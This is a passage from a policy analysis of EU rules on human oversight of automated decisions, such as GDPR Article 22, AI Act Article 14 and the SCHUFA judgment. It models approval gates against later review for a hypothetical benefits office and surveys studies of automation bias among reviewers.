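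The prohibition would be easy to avoid if any human involvement were enough. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, which Levitina summarises, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider information besides the system's output. In one court case, four drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts after its systems had flagged suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention in three of the deactivations. Nobody had heard these drivers, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

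Baum and Laux argue that Article 22, as worded, is about whether a person was part of the decision, while Article 14 is about whether that person was effective. This describes the wording fairly, but the guidelines and the Uber case reduce the difference, because a company that relies on its reviewers to escape Article 22 must be able to show what they could see and do.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A decision can therefore occur before the lender acts. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and passes the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA for information about her score. The agency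 argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender took the decision. Accepting that argument would have left a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would have taken no decision.

The judgment does not specify how much reliance counts as "strongly". A lender that refuses almost everyone with a low score probably meets the test, while one that treats the score as one of ten factors may not. In any case, an employee's signature at the end of the process does not establish that a person actually made the decision.

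Levitina points out that if a person's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, the organisation may conclude that it no longer has to tell people about the automated part. The people affected may then never learn that they could have challenged a system's influence on the decision. Article 26(11) of the AI Act will partly address this problem by requiring deployers of Annex III systems to inform people when a system makes or helps to make decisions about them, so the duty applies even when a caseworker makes the final decision.

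Lawmakers may soon change Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but these have taken longer than the AI Act amendments now in force. The changes to Article 22 mainly concern the exception for contracts. At present, an equally effective human alternative can count against a company's claim that an automated decision was necessary. Under the proposal, as Turki describes it, the mere possibility of such an alternative would no longer be enough to defeat that claim. The European Trade Union Institute applied the change to the Uber case and concluded that it would have strengthened the company's position.

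The member states have been more cautious about the structure of Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the apparent removal of changes to the article from an early Council text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The preamble to the Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still describes Article 22 as a right but keeps the clarification about contracts. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). A few days later, Rijo (2026) noted in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament had no position yet, and in mid-November Turki described the proposal as still under discussion there. The existing Article 22 therefore continues to apply.

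### Air passengers and platform workers

Under the Passenger Name Record Directive, a national unit compares air passengers' booking data with police databases and with criteria that may point to terrorism or serious crime. An official must review each positive match individually before the authorities act on it. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the Court of Justice noted the need for this review, which in 2018 and 2019 showed that the automated match had been wrong for at least five out of six people identified.

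The Court also required member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules, and required the authorities to prefer the reviewer's finding over the automated result. It ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because it might be impossible to understand why an opaque system had flagged a passenger, which would make it harder for that passenger to challenge the result in court. But officials review only the passengers whom the system has flagged, so they can clear innocent people but will not notice anyone the system has missed.

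The Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, requires a person to make some decisions and provides for later review of others. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or any other equally detrimental decision. For other decisions that an automated system takes or supports, such as a refusal to pay for a job, the worker can demand an explanation and request a review, and the platform must reply to the request in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation.

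Platforms must also evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If platforms find a high risk of discrimination, they must take steps that may include modifying the system or stopping its use. The people who carry out this oversight need the authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so. Article 14 of the AI Act has no comparable protection, though one would have helped the Polish advisers whose managers discouraged overrides.

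Most platform workers cannot yet rely on these rules. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the necessary laws, and found that about half of the other countries were debating legislation. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by the keywords of *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). A directive generally does not bind private companies until a member state has made it national law, so in the other 23 countries, a courier whose account an algorithm has closed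 must for now rely mainly on the GDPR and existing national law.

### Which rules apply to the benefits office

The benefits office has to comply with the GDPR now and, if its system is new, with the AI Act's high-risk rules from December 2027. The rules on biometric identification, air passengers and platform work do not apply to it.

Article 14 applies in full even if a caseworker signs every refusal. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, it matters whether she really decides. The refusal is not based solely on automated processing if she reads the file, can ask the applicant for more information and may grant the claim against the system's proposal. If she signs whatever appears on the screen, the office should treat the refusal as an automated decision. The same may be true if she looks at each case but almost always follows the score. The SCHUFA judgment concerned a score that one company passed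 to another, but its reasoning would also fit an office that relies as heavily on its own system.

If caseworkers review only refusals, however carefully, the office still needs a legal basis for the approvals, which go out automatically. Article 22 is not limited to decisions that harm people. An approval that sets someone's monthly payment at 400 euros has legal effects, and the applicant may have been entitled to 600.

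The AI Act does not automatically forbid an arrangement in which nobody signs anything. The office could try to satisfy Article 14 with live monitoring, a veto window or periodic review, as long as these are effective and proportionate to the risk. The GDPR is the greater obstacle. Its contract exception does not help because a claim for a public benefit is not normally a contract, and the proposed change to that exception would make little difference. Consent is also a weak basis, since an applicant who needs the money can hardly refuse freely.

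The remaining exception is a law that authorises the automated decisions and contains suitable safeguards. According to the SCHUFA judgment, these safeguards must include at least the right to human intervention, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision. For claims that involve health data, such as those for disability benefits, Article 22(4) also requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Without a suitable law, the office has to involve a caseworker meaningfully before each decision, however good its monitoring is.

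## Choosing between approval before and review afterwards

If a law authorises automated benefit decisions, the office can choose when its caseworkers look at them. Without such a law, it can choose only which later checks to add. A person can prevent the harm from a wrong decision only before the decision takes effect. Afterwards, they can repair part of the harm and keep the system from repeating the mistake. This is why the EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight.

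### What counts as "before"

Baum and Laux count oversight as prior control if a person can still intervene before an individual output takes effect, however long ago the system produced it. Suppose the system decides 1,000 claims on Monday and the office holds the letters and payments overnight. On Tuesday morning, a supervisor checks the batch and releases it. This is prior control, because she can still stop a wrong refusal from reaching an applicant. If the letters and payments instead go out automatically at noon and she reads the log at five, she checks the decisions sooner, but only after they have taken effect.

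The office therefore has to know when its decisions take effect, and one decision can have several effects at different times. A letter ending someone's housing benefit may arrive on the 3rd, while the first missed payment falls on the 30th. A caseworker who rechecks the file on the 15th is too late to prevent the worry the letter causes, but she can still restore the benefit before a payment is missed. An office that cannot check files before sending the letters may still be able to check them before payments stop.

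Baum and Laux see reviewing outputs afterwards as a way to change the system's future behaviour, for example by adjusting its parameters or retraining it. This view is a little narrow for a benefits office, where a reviewer can also reverse the individual decision.

People can also control a system before it handles any case. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. No driver could approve the braking in time, but someone can set in advance how readily the car brakes. They count this as a form of control only if that person can later inspect how the system behaves and revise the setting, and otherwise consider it ordinary design.

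*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies a similar idea to the allocation of donor kidneys. Its system uses rules that people can read, so clinicians can audit 113 rules instead of 21,574 individual organs. They review each rule before the system automates any decision. They can provisionally keep the rule, return the kidneys it covers to human decision-makers, or flag it for the opposite action because of new policy or research. In a hypothetical audit, 2,710 of 20,181 kidneys, about 13 per cent, fell under rules that needed further review. The method still needs a fuller clinical review. A benefits office could use the same method to examine once, for all claims, whether a missing payslip should lead to a refusal. But auditing the rule would not reveal that the system had misread a payslip in a particular file.

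| Arrangement | When a person can intervene | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and limits set in advance | Before the system handles any case | The system decides within the limits |
| Approval gate | Before each output takes effect | Nothing takes effect |
| Veto window | Before each output takes effect, until a deadline | The output takes effect |
| Live monitoring | While the system runs, often after the first errors have gone out | The system carries on |
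| Periodic review | After outputs have taken effect | Errors stand unless someone complains |

Official guidance sometimes uses different categories. AESIA separates ex ante oversight, in which a person validates each action, from ex post oversight, in which a person can reverse an action later. It calls the later review "human on the loop", but Baum and Laux use that term for a supervisor with a veto. A supplier that offers a "human on the loop" may therefore mean someone who can stop a refusal or someone who reviews it later. The office should ask the supplier when this person can act.

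### When nobody gets to the file

The difference between a gate and a veto window matters most when a caseworker doesn't reach the file. If half the caseworkers are ill, a gate may leave 500 applicants waiting, while a veto window may let 500 decisions go out unread. A gate is usually safer when the system proposes to end an existing payment, because the payment continues while the file waits. The choice is harder for a first claim, because the applicant has no money while waiting.

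The two arrangements also put different pressures on staff. When decisions need approval first, managers can see a backlog and may press caseworkers to approve faster. When a veto window expires, no backlog forms, and unless the office records which files nobody opened, it may believe that caseworkers have checked decisions they never saw.

*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated review with AI agents as the reviewers. Under a heavy load they reviewed a much smaller share of cases, but their judgement on the cases they did review hardly changed. Reviewing the riskiest cases first, instead of in order of arrival, raised coverage from 65.6 to 91.7 per cent with the same capacity. The share of biased decisions that the reviewers caught rose from 56.2 to 79.2 per cent, but this difference was not statistically significant. AI agents do not get tired, so their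 stable judgement is little evidence of how well a tired caseworker would judge. The finding about queue order probably applies better to human reviewers. An office with a veto window should have its caseworkers read the riskiest files first, so that the files they miss are the ones least likely to matter.

### How many errors each arrangement stops

A simple model makes the choice easier to think about. Let N be the number of decisions a day, e the share that are wrong, and d the detection rate. If caseworkers check every decision at a gate, they prevent

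N · e · d

errors a day. With a veto window, the office has to multiply this by the share of files that caseworkers read before the deadline.

In periodic review, caseworkers check a share s of the decisions after they have taken effect. They prevent none of the errors in those files. They can repair the equivalent of

N · e · s · d · r

errors, where r is the share of the harm that the office can undo. If r is 0.5, finding ten wrong decisions makes up for as much harm as five of them caused.

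Suppose 2 per cent of the benefits office's 1,000 daily decisions are wrong, or 20 a day. The detection rates in the table are assumptions, and a real office would have to measure its own.

| Arrangement | Files checked a day | Detection rate | Errors stopped in time | Errors found afterwards | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on all decisions | 1,000 | 0.6 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Gate on all decisions, overloaded staff | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
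| Periodic review of a random 10% | 100 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 18.4 |
| Gate on the riskiest 10%, if they hold half the errors | 100 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 | 12 |

The full gate stops the most errors as long as caseworkers stay attentive. If their detection rate falls below 0.4, it stops fewer errors than the gate on the riskiest files and takes ten times as many checks. The full gate's workload makes such a fall more likely, because the office's ten caseworkers have about four minutes per file if they check all 1,000, compared with 42 minutes if they check 100. Heavy workloads and targets weakened human review in Poland and Australia, so the office should not assume that a detection rate measured on a quiet day will hold in a busy month.

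Random review does poorly in this comparison partly because it comes late and partly because it doesn't target the riskiest files. With the same number of checks and the same detection rate, the gate on the riskiest files stops five times as many errors as random review finds. All of that gap comes from choosing the files better, because caseworkers who reviewed the same 100 risky files a week after the decisions would find the same 8 errors. The delay would reduce what they could repair, by half if r is 0.5. Replacing random review with a targeted gate therefore improves both the choice of files and the timing. An office that has no legal or practical way to hold decisions back can still choose the files better.

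### Finding the riskiest files

The targeted gate depends on the assumption that a tenth of the files hold half the errors. In some settings the concentration may be even greater. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked hiring decisions by a measure of the bias in each. The 5 per cent with the highest scores included 55 per cent of all harmed candidates, while a random 5 per cent included about 6 per cent. A reviewer following this ranking had to look at 1 per cent of decisions to reach half of the harmed candidates, compared with 32 per cent when choosing files by group membership.

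These differences are large, but they concern how many harmed candidates appear in the reviewer's queue. The reviewer still has to recognise the harm in each file. The ranking is also designed to find only bias against a group, and a benefits office can make other errors, such as wrongly refusing an applicant because of a misread bank statement.

The files most likely to be wrong are also not always the ones most worth checking. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which uses an environmental case study, proves which cases an organisation should send to a reviewer when it can afford only a fixed number of reviews. In slightly simplified notation, the expected saving from reviewing case x is

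Δ(x) = p(x) · c(x) − C(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the system is wrong, c(x) is the cost of that error, and C(x) is the cost of the review, including the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. The organisation should review the cases with the largest savings and stop when the next saving would be negative, even if it could afford more reviews.

Suppose a refusal of housing benefit has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and such an error costs the applicant 3,000 euros. An 80-euro grant for school supplies has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, and that error costs 80 euros. If a review costs 40 euros, reviewing the refusal saves 260 euros on average (300 minus 40), while reviewing the grant loses 8 (32 minus 40). The caseworker should review the refusal, although the system is four times as likely to be wrong about the grant.

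The proof also implies diminishing returns, because the most valuable reviews come first. In the worked example, the riskiest 100 files contain 10 errors and the other 900 also contain 10. At a detection rate of 0.8, caseworkers stop 8 errors in the first 100 checks and would need another 900 to stop 8 more.

Two assumptions behind the proof may fail in a real office. The first is that the system's error probabilities are accurate, so that about one in ten files with an estimated 10 per cent chance of error are actually wrong. A system that reads a yearly income as a monthly one may give its refusal a low probability of error, and the file will then pass as safe. The second is that sending one case to review does not change the saving from reviewing any other. This does not hold when caseworkers are tired, because each file added to the queue leaves less attention for the rest. Their fatigue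 makes the case for a small gate somewhat stronger than the proof suggests.

### When the system develops a fault

Suppose a software update makes the system misread a common type of payslip, and the error rate rises from 2 to 10 per cent. The system then makes 100 wrong decisions a day. At a detection rate of 0.6, a full gate blocks 60 of them and lets 40 through, which is twice the daily total of wrong decisions before the update.

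Without a gate, 500 wrong decisions have taken effect after five working days. However, the weekly sample now gives reviewers good reason to look for a common cause. A random tenth of the week's 5,000 decisions usually contains about 10 errors, of which reviewers find 8. It now contains about 50, and they find 40. Chance is unlikely to explain this increase, and the reviewers will probably find the cause by checking the payslips.

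The formula for periodic review leaves out this benefit. Correcting the fault prevents 80 extra errors on every following day, far more than reviewers could repair one at a time. It still matters how soon they notice the fault. If they check 100 files every day instead of 500 every Friday, they do the same amount of work but find about 8 errors on the first day, when they would normally find one or two. They may then report the fault after 100 wrong decisions rather than 500.

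A gate can also expose the fault if someone counts the rejections. At a detection rate of 0.6, caseworkers now correctly reject 60 decisions a day, up from 12. With ten caseworkers, each goes from about one rejection a day to six, and may assume it was a bad batch unless she talks to her colleagues. If the staff are overloaded and detect only a tenth of the errors, the total rises from 2 to 10, or one per caseworker, which few people would notice. Meanwhile 90 wrong decisions go out each day, or 450 in a week, which is hardly better than having no gate.

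With the targeted gate, the ranking may not flag the new fault as a risk, because the provider built the ranking before anyone had seen the fault. If the 80 additional errors fall evenly across all claims, only 8 of them land among the 100 files ranked riskiest. Caseworkers then stop about 14 of the 100 daily errors. The office also has to check a random sample of the files that the system rates as safe to find out whether the ranking works.

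Live monitoring might reveal the fault within hours, depending on the mix of errors. If all 80 are wrongful refusals, the share of refusals might rise from 20 to 28 per cent, and the supervisor will probably ask why. If half are wrongful refusals and half wrongful approvals, the share stays at 20 per cent and she sees nothing unusual on her screen.

### Patterns that a single file cannot show

A caseworker cannot detect some problems even if she reads every file carefully. Suppose the system refuses 30 per cent of claims from people born abroad and 20 per cent of similar claims from everyone else. If 200 applicants a day were born abroad, the system refuses 60 of them instead of 40. Ten caseworkers each receive two of the 20 additional refusals, and every refusal comes with a plausible reason, such as an incomplete document. A caseworker cannot see from her two files that the system excuses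 incomplete documents more often for other applicants.

Approving decisions one by one therefore cannot reveal this kind of unequal treatment unless the office pools the results and compares groups. The office can collect much of the necessary data at the approval step by recording each proposal and the caseworker's response. But someone has to analyse the data, preferably the independent overseer whom Baum and Laux recommend.

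Periodic review makes such comparisons easier, but a random sample can still miss small groups. Suppose carers make up 1 per cent of applicants, or 50 a week, and the system gets a fifth of their claims wrong. On average, the weekly 10 per cent sample contains about five carers, one of whom has received a wrong decision. If the reviewer misses that error or treats it as an isolated mistake, the other nine carers with wrong decisions may wait a long time for a correction.

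The EDPS describes sampling as "inherently retrospective", so harm may have happened before anyone looks, and notes that people outside the sample may face errors that nobody notices. It recommends representative samples and higher sampling rates where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. These measures help reviewers discover a problem sooner, but the first people affected will already have received their refusals and must rely on the office to remedy the errors.

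### The cost of delay and false rejections

Prior approval also affects the large majority of applicants, whose claims the system has decided correctly. If requiring approval for every decision adds two days to each, the office's 1,000 daily applicants together wait 2,000 extra days. Caseworkers stop 12 errors, or one for about every 167 days of added waiting. Requiring approval for only the riskiest 100 files adds 200 days and stops 8 errors, or one for every 25 days. Most people can manage two days without rent money more easily than two months, so even approval for every decision may be worth the delay. It may not be for emergency payments, because the wait itself harms an applicant without food.

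Delays can also grow. If caseworkers can approve only 800 of the day's 1,000 decisions, the backlog increases by 200 a day. After four working weeks it reaches 4,000 files, or five days' work. The office can avoid some of the delay by letting favourable decisions take effect immediately and holding only refusals for approval, though it then needs a legal basis for automating the favourable decisions.

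Caseworkers also reject some correct decisions. If f is the false-rejection rate and each false rejection leads to a wrong decision, a full gate reduces the total number of errors only if

N · e · d > N · (1 − e) · f

In the example, caseworkers stop 12 errors but also review 980 correct decisions. If they wrongly reject more than about 1.2 per cent of those correct decisions, prior approval does more harm than good. For the riskiest 100 files, which contain 90 correct decisions, the limit is almost 9 per cent.

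*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* makes the same point in terms of accuracy. Sending a group of cases to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right about them more often than the system. The system is right about 90 per cent of the riskiest files and almost 99 per cent of the others. A caseworker who decides every file herself and is right 95 per cent of the time would cut the errors in the risky group from 10 to 5, but increase those in the other 900 files from 10 to 45.

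These figures give all errors equal weight, which the office should not do. The office loses money if a caseworker changes a correct refusal to an approval, but someone may lose their home if she changes a correct approval to a refusal. The office can therefore let her approve a claim on her own when the system proposes refusal, but ask a colleague to check before she refuses a claim that the system would approve.

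### How much harm the office can undo

The hardest number in the model to estimate is r, the share of the harm that the office can undo. It usually falls with time, because an applicant who waits months for the arrears may have to borrow money at high interest.

The AI Act treats reversibility as a measure of risk in Article 7, which governs how the Commission may add uses to the high-risk list. The Commission must consider how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, and outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. Other criteria include the intensity of the harm, whether it affects many people or one group in particular, and whether those affected depend on the outcome or are in a vulnerable position. Article 7 does not specify which form of oversight to use, but its criteria are a sensible starting point for assessing the risks that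 oversight has to match. Several of them would indicate greater risk at a benefits office, since its applicants usually need the money and cannot go to another office.

Taken literally, the rule on reversibility is too blunt for choosing between arrangements. It could put a grant that arrives two days late in the same category as the loss of a home. Canada's federal government uses a finer scale. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, sets four impact levels:

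| Level | Typical impact | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | People can intervene at specific points, and a person takes the final decision |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | People can intervene at specific points, and a person takes the final decision |

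The level depends on a score from a questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, this score also reflects the context in which the system operates and the risk associated with its data. The Canadian levels have no legal force in the EU, and an office cannot use them to avoid Article 14. Their advantage is that they reflect both how long the harm lasts and whether someone can reverse it. The office could assess both factors for each type of decision, since one system may both end housing benefits and award school grants.

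AESIA takes a stricter view. Its non-binding guide usually recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even when the volume is high, and advises against relying on later review because harm to fundamental rights may be difficult to reverse. In one example, similar to the benefits office, a system proposes an amount of aid for a family, and a public official must validate it using the family's economic and social information. AESIA adds that the decision does not have to be immediate, so the official has time to check it.

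AESIA is right to be concerned about irreversible harm, but its recommendation works only if the official can properly examine each file. AESIA acknowledges that people often cannot intervene in every action when volumes are high, but it does not explain what to do if attention declines at lower volumes. In the worked example, overloaded staff validating all 1,000 decisions would stop 2 errors a day, while careful checks of the riskiest 100 would stop 8. An office that wants to follow AESIA's advice therefore needs enough caseworkers to keep the detection rate from falling.

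### A decision table

The office gains more by stopping an error before the decision takes effect if the error is severe or hard to reverse. Speed and volume determine whether caseworkers can check decisions beforehand without rushing or causing harmful delays. The last criterion, visibility, is whether a person can recognise the error from one file. If not, caseworkers will miss it even when they have enough time, and the office has to compare many decisions to find it.

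Sometimes the criteria conflict. If an error would cause severe and lasting harm but caseworkers have no time to examine the files properly, later review is a poor substitute for prior approval. The office should then stop using the system for that type of decision until it has enough staff. In less serious cases, it can combine the two arrangements. With time for 100 careful checks a day, it could check the 80 riskiest files before the decisions take effect and a random sample of 20 others afterwards. This gives up little compared with checking the 100 riskiest files beforehand, because the 20 left out of the earlier check are the least risky of the 100.

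The table applies the five criteria to typical outputs of a benefits system, assuming that a law permits the automated decisions. For emergency payments, delay is the greater danger, so the office pays first and checks later. A person still has to approve any refusal.

| Output | Can the office undo the harm? | Severity | Time before the output must take effect | Volume | Error visible in one file? | Arrangement |
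|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a housing benefit | Often not | High | Days or weeks | Low | Usually | Approval gate on every case |
| Refusing a new claim | Partly, if quickly | High | Days | High | Usually | Approval gate on the riskiest cases, veto window for the rest, random review afterwards |
| Granting an emergency payment | Mostly, by later correction | High if the payment is late | Hours | Low | Usually | Immediate payment, full review afterwards |
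| Awarding a small school grant | Yes | Low | Days | High | Usually | Periodic review by sample |
| Refusing one group more often than others | Partly | High | Days | High | No | Periodic review of pooled results, in addition to any gate |
| Blocking a suspicious payment within seconds | Usually, if quickly | Medium | Seconds | High | Sometimes | Limits set in advance, live monitoring and rapid review of blocked payments |

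## Whether reviewers catch a system's errors

The detection rates in the worked example, from 0.1 for overloaded caseworkers to 0.8 for careful ones, were assumptions. Studies of how people respond to a system's errors in hiring, medicine, child protection and bail hearings have produced widely different results, partly because they measure different things. A caseworker may notice that the system has misread a payslip but let the decision stand because changing it requires a supervisor's signature. Even if she often corrects the errors she notices, the office's decisions may not improve overall, because she may also change decisions that were correct. Many studies report mainly how often people depart from a system's advice, which is weak evidence of whether they noticed its errors or decided better.

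### Professionals advised by a fair or a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether people correct a discriminatory system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an online experiment from the summer of 2023 with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or to lend money to. The applicants came from a group of 528 volunteers who had added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back earlier that year, so the researchers knew how each had performed. The researchers paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

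Of the participants, 460 decided alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans on average. Those with the fair AI favoured neither men nor women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. Participants with the generic AI also discriminated against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not remove the bias by nationality.

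An early summary, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". A later one, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), stressed that overseers were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one. Both descriptions fit the data, because participants gave the advice little weight whichever AI it came from. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time if their judgement had been unrelated to the AI's.

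A weak influence can still cause discrimination if it always favours the same group. Suppose employers choose between an equally qualified man and woman 1,000 times and, without an AI, pick the man half the time. If an AI that always recommends the man raises his chance to 55 per cent, men get 550 of the jobs and women 450, though few of the employers could identify a decision that the AI had changed.

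Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched those preferences. Researchers call this selective adherence, and Gaudeul and colleagues cite several earlier studies of it, including Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's 2023 article on public-sector decisions. It would be a serious problem in a benefits office, where a caseworker who distrusts young unemployed men might accept the system's refusals of their claims without scrutiny but question its refusals of everyone else's.

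The experiment offers only weak evidence of selective adherence. Participants' preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. A person who ignores an AI will still agree with it more often when its recommendations match their own preferences, so this agreement does not show that the advice changed anyone's mind.

Most participants would also have earned significantly more by always following the AI, even the discriminatory one, so those with the generic AI had a financial reason to follow it. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. An overseer under Article 14 should have this guidance, as well as training and authority. The experiment is therefore better evidence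 of what professionals do when they are only given advice than of what a prepared overseer can do.

### What reviewers notice in medical images

In medicine, researchers can often establish the right answer, which makes it easier to tell whether a reviewer has missed an error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

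| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers did not test the radiologists without suggestions, a limitation they acknowledge, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. If they would have rated half of the images correctly on their own, wrong suggestions account for 30 points of the drop and right ones for the other 30.

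The readers also rejected good advice, giving a wrong rating about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was right. At these rates, inexperienced readers would get about 62 per cent of the main set of 40 right, compared with 70 per cent for the suggestions alone. Their changes would do more harm than good even with a system that made this many errors.

A pilot study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 compared readers' performance with and without a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. According to a trade report, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with the tool. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. In cases where the tool wrongly marked healthy tissue,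 however, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 per cent.

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 study of hiring, quotes a definition that divides these mistakes into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow wrong advice. Reviewers can examine a wrong mark and dismiss it, but when a mark is missing, they have no particular place to look. Eye-tracking in the pilot is consistent with this, though the differences were small. Readers fixed their gaze on images of cancers the tool had missed 0.44 times per second with the tool and 0.47 times without it.

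The benefits office should therefore expect its caseworkers to miss facts that the system overlooks. A caseworker can check a flag for undeclared income against the bank statement, but if the system overlooks a disabled child who entitles the family to a higher payment, she will notice only if she checks for this herself. Thorough checking also matters outside medicine. In *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on selecting job applicants, how thoroughly participants checked the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions.

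Readers of medical scans do not always dismiss an AI's wrong marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23 per cent of readings, down from 63 per cent without AI. The rate fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced ones. With 30 readings per group, these figures are rough, but they suggest that experience protects people better when they have a specific mark to evaluate.

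### From noticing an error to acting on it

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, in the United States, used a tool that sometimes showed them the wrong risk score. The workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for each report. It also labelled the cases with the highest risk of a child's removal from home as "mandatory" investigations, which workers could close only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done.

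Workers overrode the tool's "mandatory" label, by not investigating, in 34 per cent of all the cases that carried it and in 43 per cent of those that carried it only because of the fault. This suggests that they could tell wrong labels from right ones to some extent. But they still investigated 57 per cent of the wrongly labelled cases, and they would probably have overridden many of the wrong labels that they did override anyway, given how often they overrode labels in general.

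They were much better at finding risks that the tool had understated. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 per cent of the others. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they were about equally likely to investigate however low the displayed score was. Their choices also seem to have been sensible, because in the same range of displayed scores, social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the tool had understated the risk, but after only 15 per cent of the rest.

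In the mammography pilot, by contrast, radiologists missed many of the cancers that the AI had missed. This may be because they were looking at the same images as the AI, whereas the call workers heard the caller and could consult the county's records, where the inputs were still correct. The call workers had also learned to decide without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both factors probably helped, and ask whether staff who start after a tool is introduced would do as well. A benefits office could face this problem within a few years, once most of its caseworkers have only ever assessed claims with the system.

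The researchers could not vary these factors one at a time, because they were analysing past decisions. The recalculated score is also still an estimate of the risk, though a better one than the faulty score, so some families with a high recalculated score will have been safe and some with a low one will not.

The study also doesn't establish why workers let so many wrong labels stand. Some may not have noticed the errors, while others may have had doubts but decided not to ask a supervisor. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) developed a theoretical model of situations like the second one, in which a recommendation gives the decision-maker information but can also act as a default that she is reluctant to depart from. A judge may hesitate to overrule a warning that a defendant is dangerous, even if she doubts it, because she will have to answer for the decision if something goes wrong.

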